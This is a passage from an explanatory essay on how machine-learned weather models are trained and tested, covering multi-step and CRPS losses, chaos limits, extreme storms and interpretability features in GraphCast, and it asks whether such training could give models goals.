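expected squared error = (forecast − m)² + v

No forecast can reduce v, so the best choice is m. On a map, this averaging produces blur. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will occur in one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal chance. A sharp forecast puts it in one cell. If the storm occurs in the other, the loss counts both the false storm and the missed one, for a total of 2, so the expected error is 1. A blurred forecast puts a storm of strength ½ in each cell, and its error is ¼ + ¼ = ½ in either case. Meteorologists call the sharp forecast's extra error the double penalty. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) gives it as the reason multi-step training blurs forecasts.

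Uncertainty is small six hours ahead, so the average of the possible outcomes still looks like real weather. It is much larger three days ahead, and multi-step training includes errors at that range in the loss. According to *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026), multi-step training makes a single forecast behave like the average of an ensemble.

Lam and colleagues measured the effect by comparing versions of GraphCast whose training ended at different rollout lengths. Versions trained on longer rollouts were more accurate at long lead times and tended to be less accurate at short ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because each added rollout step also meant 1,000 more training updates, but they doubt that this made much difference. They suggest that forecasters could combine several versions, using each at the lead times where it is most accurate.

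Blurring explains only part of the gain at long lead times. When Lam and colleagues fitted the best possible blurring filter to each version of the model, the versions trained on longer rollouts still had lower errors. The filters generally helped a version only at lead times longer than its training rollouts, which suggests that training had already made it blur by about the right amount at shorter lead times.

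The loss of accuracy at short lead times is less consistent across models. FastNet's developers followed GraphCast's method and expected the six-hour error to rise, since six-hour accuracy was no longer the only target. It generally did, but the coarser of their two models improved slightly after the first stage of fine-tuning, which they took as a sign that its one-step training had ended too soon. *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) tested models that forecast a single region in hourly steps. Training on twelve-step rollouts made the forecasts smoother but did not seem to harm the first few hours. Twelve hourly steps cover only half a day, over which the weather is fairly predictable, so training on them probably sacrifices less short-range accuracy than training on GraphCast's three days.

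Some developers prefer to keep small-scale detail in their forecasts. *AICON* (2026) presents an operational model with three-hour steps, trained without rollouts. When its developers experimentally fine-tuned a 52-kilometre version on 24-hour rollouts, the small-scale features in its forecasts became weaker.

### Losses that reward a range of outcomes

An ensemble model needs a different loss, because squared error would push every member of the ensemble towards the same average. Alet and colleagues trained WeatherNext 2 on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For each training case, the network makes two forecasts from different random numbers. If they give x₁ and x₂ for some quantity at some place, and the recorded value is y, the loss is

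½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part penalises distance from the record, and the second part rewards the two forecasts for differing from each other.

Suppose a quantity will be +1 or −1, with equal chance. Under squared error, a forecast of 0 has a penalty of 1, while a random choice between +1 and −1 has an average penalty of 2 (0 half the time and 4 the other half). Squared error therefore favours 0, a value that never occurs. Under CRPS, two forecasts of 0 have a penalty of 1. Two independent random choices between +1 and −1 have an average penalty of ½, because each is on average 1 away from the outcome and CRPS subtracts half the distance between the two, which also averages 1. So CRPS favours forecasts that reproduce the real odds.

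This works only if the two forecasts are independent. If the network could make one always +1 and the other always −1, the loss would fall to 0, which is lower than the loss for two forecasts that correctly reflect the odds. WeatherNext 2 can't do this because it computes each forecast from its own random numbers, without using the other forecast.

Alet and colleagues apply the score to each place and quantity separately, so the loss doesn't reward forecasts whose weather fits together across the map. That coherence comes from the network's design. They list several other models that use CRPS or a variant, including AIFS-CRPS, an ensemble version of ECMWF's learned model.

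GenCast uses diffusion to learn the full distribution of possible next states. Its training adds noise to the recorded next state, and the network learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the two preceding states. This training objective applies to the whole map jointly, unlike the CRPS used for WeatherNext 2.

Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast and FourCastNet each issue a single forecast. Under the usual measures of error, such a forecast scores best on average when it gives a central outcome, which is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error.

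### Which models train on one step

FourCastNet's training was a shorter version of GraphCast's. According to *FourCastNet* (2022), the developers first trained the network on one step with a squared-error loss, for 80 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned it on two steps, using the sum of the two losses.

Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) rejected this approach in *Pangu-Weather*. They argued that two-step training needs twice the memory, which leaves room only for a smaller network, and that training through repeated steps can be unstable. They used longer steps instead. In seven-day tests, accuracy fell dramatically with the one-hour network, rapidly with the six-hour one and much less with the 24-hour one. One-step training therefore need not be short-range, since the 24-hour network's next step is a whole day ahead, with no intermediate output for training to adjust.

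Full multi-step training of Aurora, which has 1.3 billion parameters, would take a lot of memory. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) explains that Aurora's developers reduced the memory needed by fine-tuning the model on rollouts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts only small added matrices, in this case in the attention layers.

The usual reason given for multi-step training is that small errors accumulate and carry a network into states unlike any in its training data, where its next output may be even worse. GenCast's developers did not use multi-step rollouts in training, but *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) singles GenCast out for staying stable over long forecasts.

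Alet and colleagues trained WeatherNext 2 with 540,000 updates on single-step forecasts, then 10,000 on rollouts of two to eight steps, with corrections passing back through the rollout. They call the second stage "helpful, but not essential". To test this, they built a reduced version with the same size and time step as GenCast and trained it only on single steps. It beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets, and multi-step training improved it further.

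*Tyche* (2026) reports a larger benefit from multi-step training in another ensemble model. Without it, the model accumulated increasingly severe errors over a ten-day forecast. Fine-tuning the model with CRPS on its own rollouts limited those errors.

| Model | One-step training | Multi-step training | What the loss favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 80 passes through the data | Two steps | Average outcome |
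| Pangu-Weather | 100 passes for each of four networks | None | A central outcome |
| GraphCast | 300,000 updates | 11,000 updates, 2 to 12 steps | Average outcome |
| Aurora | Main training | Fine-tuning of small added matrices | A central outcome |
| GenCast | All of its training | None | Full distribution over the map |
| WeatherNext 2 | 540,000 updates | 10,000 updates, 2 to 8 steps | Full distribution at each place |

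### A toy case with two steps

Adding one step to the earlier example shows what multi-step training can reward. A state starts at 0, moves to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and then moves to 2 from either value. A network receives only the current number and is trained to forecast both steps with squared error as the loss.

One-step training uses only recorded states as inputs. When the input is 0, the best output is the average next state, which is also 0, and the expected squared error is 1. In a rollout, this output becomes the next input, so the network must output 0 again. The true state is now 2, so the second squared error is 4 and the total is 5.

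Two-step training scores the whole rollout, so a first output of 1 does better. This forecast is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its expected error rises to 2. But the network then receives 1 as its next input and can correctly output 2, so the total error over both steps falls to 2.

A first output of 0.01 is even better. It is so close to the average that its expected error is only 1.0001, but because it differs from 0, the network can use it as a sign that one step has passed and output 2.

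| First output | Expected error | Second output | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 2 | 0 | 1.0001 |

The outputs 1 and 0.01 both lose some accuracy at the first step but gain more at the second. An output of 1 forecasts one of two equally likely outcomes. The extra 0.01 is only a signal to the network's next step and does not describe the weather.

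This example shows what a multi-step loss permits, not what GraphCast does. Such a mark would be less useful in GraphCast, which also receives the previous state and the time of day as inputs, and these can help distinguish one step from the next. The mark also requires the network to turn a difference of 0.01 in its input into a difference of 1.99 in its output, and the network would magnify any other small error near 0 in the same way.

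Multi-step training also made GraphCast's forecasts blurrier. They should have become sharper if the training had taught GraphCast to pick one outcome early, as the output 1 does. A faint mark is harder to rule out. GraphCast's forecasts contain small artificial patterns, about 100 kilometres in wavelength, which appear to grow with lead time. Lam and colleagues believe these arise when the network transfers data between its grid and its mesh. An earlier weather model of the same type had them too, so we need not suppose they carry a signal.

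An ideal ensemble model would gain nothing from either trick. After one-step training, it would output +1 or −1 with equal chance, and then 2 from either. Its expected CRPS would be ½ at the first step and 0 at the second, the lowest possible at each. In general, if a model has learned the exact probability of each next state, repeated sampling gives the correct probabilities at every later step. Multi-step training helps real ensemble models because they learn these probabilities only approximately. With squared error, the steps can conflict even for a perfect learner, as in the toy case.

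### What the early outputs steer

Multi-step training does shape outputs for their effects, but the only thing those outputs affect is the model's own next input. In the two-step formula, y₁ and y₂ are fixed numbers from an archive. If the second day's weather responded to the first day's forecast, the formula would need a third term:

− 2(x₂ − y₂) × (change in y₂ per unit change in x₁)

If forecasts could affect the weather they are scored against, training could lower the loss by moving the weather towards the forecast. ERA5 is a record of past weather, which GraphCast's forecasts cannot change, so training never rewards GraphCast for steering the atmosphere, however long the rollout.

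Kenton and colleagues detect agents using a cut that has a close counterpart in weather models. Feeding the recorded state into the second step, instead of the predicted one, removes the link between the first output and what follows, which leaves one-step training. GraphCast versions with less multi-step training tended to be more accurate at short lead times. Taken at face value, this means that training adapts early outputs to their effects on later forecasts, and adapts them less when those effects have less influence on the loss.

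This evidence is ambiguous, though, because the same network computes every step. Training it to do better on the third day can change its first step even if no correction passes through the first output. A better experiment would train two copies of GraphCast on the same rollouts and block the corrections between steps in one of them. Lam and colleagues varied only the length of the rollouts, which changes both which steps the network is trained on and how far corrections pass back through earlier steps.

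### The same question in language models

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In these models, the corrections from later errors pass through internal results that the model reuses at later positions, not through its outputs.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine named the two explanations for early results that turn out to be useful later. Pre-caching is preparation for later steps, and breadcrumbs are a chance overlap between what helps now and what helps later. To measure pre-caching, they compared models given ordinary training with models given myopic training.

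They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching clearly helps. Each position in a sequence holds a random number x. The right answer is usually x, but occasionally it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position, where it is of no immediate use, and add them up when needed. Networks with ordinary training learned to do this, while those with myopic training barely beat a network that always outputs zero. When the sum came up 30% of the time, the loss was 0.003 with ordinary training, 1.03 with myopic training and 1.26 for constant zeros. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even when the sum came up only 1% of the time, which gave a stored sine less than a one in ten chance of being useful.

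The result was very different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A third model, which couldn't use internal results from earlier positions, had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier results without being trained to prepare those results for later tokens. They also trained a network purely for the present token and let it read the ordinary model's earlier results. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so training for later tokens had reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the present token very little.

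Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that pre-caching became more important as models grew and was no longer negligible at the largest sizes. They started these runs from models that had already had ordinary training, so they did not measure what myopic training alone would produce.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The researchers fitted simple functions to predict tokens further ahead from the model's internal state, and checked which features of that state the functions relied on. Features that resulted more from pre-caching contributed less to these predictions at every distance tested. The researchers conclude that this ability to look ahead comes mainly from breadcrumbs, not implicit planning.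 They treat pre-caching as a separate phenomenon, so the result does not rule it out in Gemma 2.

Weather models have less room than language models to do hidden computation for later steps. GraphCast passes only its forecast from one step to the next, so anything it computed for a later step would have to be part of the predicted weather, where it would usually count as error. A language model can store such a result internally, which uses some of its capacity but doesn't have to change its current output.

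Breadcrumbs are almost inevitable in weather forecasting, because an accurate state six hours ahead is also a good starting point for the next six hours. GenCast and the reduced WeatherNext 2 show how well a model can forecast by relying on this alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since all their computation serves the immediate prediction. For ensemble forecasts, the loss of skill from myopic training can be small. Multi-step training matters more for models that issue a single forecast. Under squared error, their best output is an average of possible states, which may be unlike any state the real atmosphere takes.

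## How far ahead do the models represent the atmosphere correctly?

The learned models represent a good deal of atmospheric physics, though in a smoothed form and mainly for kinds of weather that occur in their training data. This matters because a network might forecast ten days ahead just by continuing familiar patterns six hours at a time, without representing how one part of the atmosphere affects another. If GraphCast did only that, we could infer little from its lack of goals about systems that really model the future.

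### Artificial weather with known answers

One way to tell physics from pattern-matching is to give a model a situation unlike its training data, where meteorologists already know what should happen. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average state of the atmosphere over a season, which is smoother than any single day in the training record. Left alone, the network would move this average towards something else, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

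next state = N(present state) − [N(average) − average] + forcing

N is the network, and the forcing is zero in all but one of the experiments. Without a disturbance, the formula returns the average state unchanged, so any weather that develops must come from the disturbance the experimenters add. Real disturbances take time to travel, and in all four experiments the added disturbance also spread outwards at a plausible speed. Nothing in Pangu-Weather's training enforces this, and Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to change the whole globe at once.

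The first experiment warmed a broad region of tropical air by a tenth of a degree per day. After five days, the effect was small and close to the heating. By day 20, a train of waves extended far outside the tropics and shifted the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface by more than 100 metres in places. Classical theory predicts a pattern of this kind. The second experiment placed a dip in the jet stream over the western North Pacific in winter. A storm formed at the surface and matured over four days, and smaller storms called polar lows appeared behind it. With summer conditions, the storms were much weaker and no polar lows appeared.

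In the third and hardest experiment, Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500-hectopascal surface by 100 metres over one patch of ocean but left the wind and temperature unchanged, a combination that rarely occurs outside the tropics. Real air would start to flow into the low, and the Earth's rotation would turn it until it circled the low instead. In Pangu-Weather, the added wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three. After six hours, the wind blew almost parallel to the height contours, and the depression had shrunk to 58 metres. The timing is about right, since a Foucault pendulum at that latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn.

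In the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam put areas of low pressure of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic. Only those deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew rapidly into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the starting state, a disturbance that had previously intensified died away. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour. Pangu-Weather has no equation for this, so it must have learned the connection from data.

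These results are hard to explain if the network only continues familiar patterns, but they are qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and did not run the same ones in a physics-based model, so the results show that the responses have the right form, but not that they have the right size.

Later tests had more mixed results. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather reproduces a typhoon's warm core and the link between temperature and the height of pressure surfaces. The paper also split the wind into the part that balances the pressure pattern and the remainder. Two physics-based models reproduced the observed size of both parts, but Pangu-Weather's winds did not necessarily follow the physical law.

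*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) compared four models over 60-day rollouts. After the first 30 days, it inserted real temperatures from ERA5 and checked whether each model adjusted its other quantities to match, as a physics-based model would. GraphCast's adjustment of pressure heights was the weakest, while the other three models captured the expected response. Only Aurora and Prithvi WxC, another model built to be adapted to many tasks, kept a clear improvement in tropical winds. Learned models evidently differ in how much physics they have learned, even when their ordinary forecasts are about equally good.

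Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that two of the most recent ensemble models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, reproduce the way a cyclone's winds and central pressure vary together in ECMWF's analyses, once differences in overall storm strength are removed. WeatherNext 2 does this even though its loss does not directly reward making wind and pressure agree.

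### The limit that chaos sets

Every forecast starts from an imperfect description of the atmosphere, and the errors grow. Errors of the size found in current forecasts double roughly once a day. If smaller errors grew at the same rate, each halving of the starting error would add one day of useful forecast, and cutting it a thousandfold would add about ten (since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000). Forecasters could then predict the weather any length of time ahead, given good enough measurements.

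In the real atmosphere, however, smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first halving of the starting error extends the forecast by one day, the next by half a day, the next by a quarter, and so on. The total gain can never exceed two days, however many times we halve the error. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, which is a stronger claim than the familiar one that small causes can have large effects. Tiny errors first grow inside thunderstorms, where they can make the cloud pattern unrecognisable within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards, and after about two weeks they have changed even the largest weather systems.

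Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather behaves this way. They ran sets of five forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and measured how far the winds in the five forecasts drifted apart. They did the same with ICON, a German physics-based model. Over three days, the variance of Pangu-Weather's winds grew by a factor of only 3.1, and by the end it was about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. With realistic starting errors, Pangu-Weather's variance was only 1.9 times smaller than ICON's.

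Three years later, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast, the second FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, a Google model that solves the equations for large-scale motion and uses a network for the rest. None of them reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, small errors grew no faster than large ones, which would imply that weather is predictable indefinitely far ahead.

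GraphCast's forecast limit levelled off at about 15 days as the starting error shrank, not far from ICON's 12 to 13 days, but it depended partly on the chip running the model, which a limit set by the weather shouldn't. In ICON the early errors grow where it is raining, while in GraphCast they were scattered evenly over the map. Selz and Craig attribute GraphCast's early errors largely to rounding in the graphics chips that run the network. When they ran GraphCast on an ordinary processor, the early spread was about five times smaller and the apparent limit moved to 17 days.

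Selz and Craig suspect the training data. Reanalyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the tiny differences in these experiments, so a network trained on them cannot learn what such differences do. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for being too coarse. They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The training data came straight from the equations, so it contained no observation errors.

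Twelve networks had the same design and the same loss, and differed only in how complete their training data was. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step had errors that grew rapidly, much as in the true system, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

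Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Run by itself, its 24-hour network usefully forecasts the large-scale pattern for 9.3 days, by a standard measure of correlation with the real weather. The one-hour network was trained on much shorter intervals, and its small errors grow more like those in ICON, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the successful networks learn the average effect of small, fast processes on the large-scale weather without representing those processes, and so avoid the errors those processes bring. They do not claim that the one-hour network shows the true butterfly effect, because even hourly ERA5 data leaves out a great deal.

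Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A physics-based model can't do this for long, because friction and mixing destroy information, and small errors grow rapidly when the equations are solved in reverse. The learned models managed it for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the networks still don't treat the two directions of time alike, because the past remains harder to predict than the future, and because the same design behaves much more like real physics when it gets more complete data. The networks have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. Richards describes an estimate that Pangu-Weather's forecasts resolve features only down to 500 to 700 kilometres, although its grid is as fine as GraphCast's.

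This hardly matters for everyday forecasts. The butterfly effect becomes dominant only when errors in the starting conditions fall to about a tenth of their present size, so current forecasts fail for more ordinary reasons first. It does matter if someone uses a learned model to study how predictable the atmosphere is, because a network can forecast very well for nine days and still misrepresent why forecasts fail after two weeks.

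### Weather more extreme than the training record

A physics-based model solves the same equations for a record-breaking storm as for a weak one, but a learned model has to generalise from the storms in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well learned models do this. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the training data. Since real examples are scarce, the researchers created artificial ones by removing strong storms from that data.

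Sun and colleagues trained five versions of FourCastNet on different selections of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on the full record, and another on data with no tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above anywhere in the world. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest on the scale. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. According to the study's 2024 preprint, all the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the usual scores would not have revealed this failure.

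Other versions of the network were trained without the strong cyclones of just one ocean basin, either the Atlantic or the western Pacific. They could still forecast Category 5 storms in that basin by applying what they had learned about strong storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The network had not managed what they call extrapolation, which is forecasting strong storms after seeing only weak ones.

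In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai with rainfall expected there about once in 150 years. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how three learned models forecast it. Averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide, ERA5 shows 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training record for that area. GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, and GraphCast still predicted more than 40 at eight days. The third model, FuXi, got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 millimetres. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so the learned models had no special advantage here.

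The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues found no evidence of extrapolation and conclude that GraphCast and AIFS learned from those storms. Their evidence is less direct than for FourCastNet because retraining GraphCast from scratch without the relevant storms would have cost too much. Instead, they fine-tuned a model on altered data and traced which parts of the map influence its forecast for Dubai.

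Newer models forecast cyclones better, but it is still unclear whether they can extrapolate. Chalumeau and colleagues evaluated 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2's model gave better probability forecasts of the storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 comparable cases, but the strongest winds it predicted were still too weak. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and later training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, did not remove the bias.

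WeatherNext Cyclones largely overcomes this weakness by training on an archive of past storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model predicts storm strength better than HAFS, a specialised high-resolution US model. We don't know how it would handle a storm stronger than any in the archive, because nobody has tested it by withholding strong storms from its training. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) still describes record-breaking extremes as a fundamental limitation of learned models, which can do worse on them than physics-based models.

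### Useful odds after two weeks

After about two weeks, the starting state no longer determines which days will be stormy. Some parts of the climate system change more slowly, though, and make certain kinds of weather more or less likely. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large region of tropical storms that moves slowly eastwards. A sudden warming of the stratosphere over the pole can also affect surface weather for weeks. The ocean and the state of the land influence the weather too, but still only weakly at this range.

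To see why such information helps, suppose slow conditions make a mild week 60% likely in half of all winters and 40% likely in the other half. One forecaster ignores them and always gives a 50% chance. Another checks them and gives 60% or 40%. We score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a mild week, 0 otherwise). The first forecaster's average penalty is 0.25 and the second's is 0.24. Neither can tell whether a particular week will be mild, but the small gain is reliable, which makes it useful to an energy company that makes the same decision every winter.

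In December 2026, ECMWF announced the experimental use of a learned model for forecasts of this kind, up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that the model takes about 40 steps of 24 hours each, and that these long steps limit the build-up of errors, as they do in Pangu-Weather. Its grid points are about one degree apart, which is coarser than in ECMWF's shorter-range learned ensemble. To follow the slow signals, the model has extra levels in the stratosphere and tracks the heat that the Earth radiates to space, which shows where tropical storms are active.

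Forecasts several weeks ahead depend on events that occur only a few times a year, so one year of testing is not enough. ECMWF therefore kept 2007 to 2011 out of its machine-learned model's training data. From the second week to the sixth, the model matched the skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with much smaller systematic errors. It also forecast the tropical storm activity of the Madden–Julian Oscillation about eight days further ahead. In live operation, 45 members of its ensemble predicted, 17 days in advance, a sudden stratospheric warming in November.

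On 29 November, the model favoured a mild Christmas week for most of Europe, about 1 °C above normal. ECMWF describes this as a shift in likelihood, not a precise forecast. Other learned models also forecast this far ahead. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) lists FuXi-S2S, which forecasts daily averages up to 42 days ahead.

### What a rollout of decades or centuries predicts

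Some learned models run for much longer. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) had several of them simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024. They supplied the recorded sea surface temperatures throughout, so the models did not have to predict the oceans. They tested whether the models produced the right climate, including its averages, variability, trends and response to El Niño. Overall, the models did as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated the warming over the period.

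Henn and colleagues tested models on conditions outside their training range, and the models' predictions diverged. Even short forecasts show signs of this problem. Richards describes an experiment in which GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS made ten-day forecasts starting from conditions in 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 climate. The models remained skilful overall, but when they started from unusually warm conditions, all three predicted land temperatures that were too low, as if the forecasts were drifting back towards the climate in their training data.

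A thousand-year rollout in six-hour steps would take nearly one and a half million steps. Keeping the weather realistic throughout would be an achievement, since even a slight drift per step would ruin the result long before the end. But the rollout would not predict the weather on any date in the distant future. If we changed the starting state slightly and ran it again, a good model would produce different weather from the first month onwards, with the same long-run averages. The rollout would predict what kinds of weather occur, and how often, under the sea temperatures and other conditions its users supplied. If those conditions stayed at today's values, it would simulate a thousand years of today's climate rather than predict the climate of the year 3000.

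Such a sample would be most useful for studying rare events. A storm that comes once in 150 years should appear six or seven times in a thousand years, whereas four decades of ERA5 may contain none. But the learned models are also least trustworthy for rare events, because a model that cannot extrapolate may never produce a storm stronger than those in its training data, however long it runs.

These models forecast far ahead by applying a short step many times. The step captures enough physics that heating in the tropics disturbs the forecast weather far away about two weeks later, which is more than continuing a pattern. GraphCast therefore has a model of the future, so the absence of one can't explain why it lacks goals. That model covers only the atmosphere, and it becomes unreliable when the weather goes beyond anything in the training record.

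## What has been found inside the networks?

Researchers have found features inside GraphCast that track cyclones, rainfall and the seasons. By changing one of these features, they can make GraphCast forecast a stronger or weaker hurricane. None of the studies of weather models described below reports finding a goal, but the researchers did not look for one. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a network's output from its internal numbers. Most of the field's methods come from research on language models.

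### Splitting a node's numbers into features

GraphCast holds 512 numbers, called neurons, at each of 40,962 mesh nodes after each of its 16 layers, or rounds of message passing. Interpreting neurons one at a time often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more than 512 things with 512 numbers if each thing has its own combination of numbers and only a few things are present at once.

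A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for such combinations. It rewrites the numbers at a node as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

α = TopK( W_enc (v − b) )

v̂ = W_dec α + b

Here v is the node's 512 numbers, and α has one entry, called an activation, for each pattern on the list. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one pattern of 512 numbers, which researchers call a feature, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to bring the reconstruction v̂ close to v. A node under a storm at noon might be reconstructed from a storm feature, a daylight feature and a few features that depend on the place. The autoencoder has no labels for storms or daylight, so researchers must work out afterwards what each feature represents.

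In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied this method to GraphCast. They ran the model for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 state between 1979 and 2019, which produced 2.39 billion sets of 512 numbers per layer. Their main autoencoder covers layer 8, halfway through the processor. It has 4,096 features, with 32 active at each node.

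To find a cyclone feature, the researchers used maps for 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked tropical cyclones, and measured how well each feature alone could identify the marked nodes. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged nodes that have a cyclone with the share of cyclone nodes that the feature flags. A perfect match scores 1, and the best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. If cyclones covered 100 nodes and the feature flagged 100 nodes with that score, 48 of the flagged nodes would have a cyclone.

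The best single neuron scored 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette call essentially random. That description may be too harsh, because nodes without a cyclone outnumber nodes with one by about 10,000 to one. Even a neuron that flagged 95% of the cyclone nodes and only 5% of the rest would score about 0.004. The feature's advantage may come mostly from staying at zero where there is no cyclone.

Results for other kinds of weather were less clear. For atmospheric rivers, the best single neuron scored 0.30, not far behind the best features. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts the usual flow, no feature scored above 0.1. Some features followed the layout of GraphCast's mesh and were often unrelated to the weather.

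Two features rise and fall over the year with the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. Sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it from the weather, though they stress that they have shown only a correlation. A simpler explanation would be that the features follow the average seasonal cycle of the ice using only the time of year and the position of each point, both of which GraphCast receives. A better test would be to compare each feature on the same date in years with a lot of ice and years with little.

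As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast whose internal numbers were still random. Its features also had daily and seasonal rhythms, because the weather data has them, so a rhythm alone does not show that the network has learned anything. Comparing the features by eye, they found that those of the random network mostly responded to fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained network corresponded much more closely to weather phenomena.

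### Making a predicted hurricane stronger

A feature that is active wherever there are hurricanes might have no influence on the forecast, or it might respond to something simpler, such as rotating air at certain latitudes. To find out, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the cyclone feature while GraphCast was running. At every node where it was active, they replaced the node's numbers v with

v + γ × α × d

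where α is the feature's activation, d is its pattern of 512 numbers, and γ sets the size of the change. With γ = 0.1 the feature is 10% stronger, and with γ = −0.5 it has half its normal strength. The rest of the computation ran as usual.

They started a ten-day forecast on 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was about to intensify rapidly, and made the same change at all 40 steps. The stronger the feature, the faster the predicted winds and the lower the central pressure. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died away over land. Only the largest increase, γ = 0.5, produced an impossible runaway storm. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

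They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. One check was hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure difference between two heights matches the weight of the air between them. Another was conservation of mass. Both largely held. The third check is specific to cyclones. Air circling the eye tends to fly outwards, and the pressure gradient has to hold it in:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = v²/r + f × v

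In this formula, v is the wind speed around the eye, r the distance from it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that represents the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the eye and Ida's latitude, a wind of 40 metres per second requires a slope of about 3.5 metres per kilometre. If the wind increases by 10%, the slope must increase by about 20%. For moderate values of γ, the altered forecasts kept this balance, so changing one feature in the middle of the network changed wind and pressure together in the right proportion.

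There are two possible explanations for this. The feature may represent a whole hurricane, including its wind and pressure, or it may represent something cruder, and later layers may adjust the rest of the storm to match. MacMillan and Ouellette leave the question open. The second explanation is plausible because learned models can make such adjustments. When Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather an area of low pressure without the matching wind, the network added most of that wind within hours.

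Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, reports similar results for SONNY, a smaller weather model. Cheon replaced the fixed threshold in an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a curve learned separately for each feature. The modified autoencoder used 975 of its 1,024 features, compared with 566 for the ordinary version. One of its features was most active over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019, for which the ordinary autoencoder had no good match. Both versions had a feature within three degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut. Cheon also reports that changing individual features shifted temperature forecasts by up to 3 °C in the regions concerned.

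### One storm, many features

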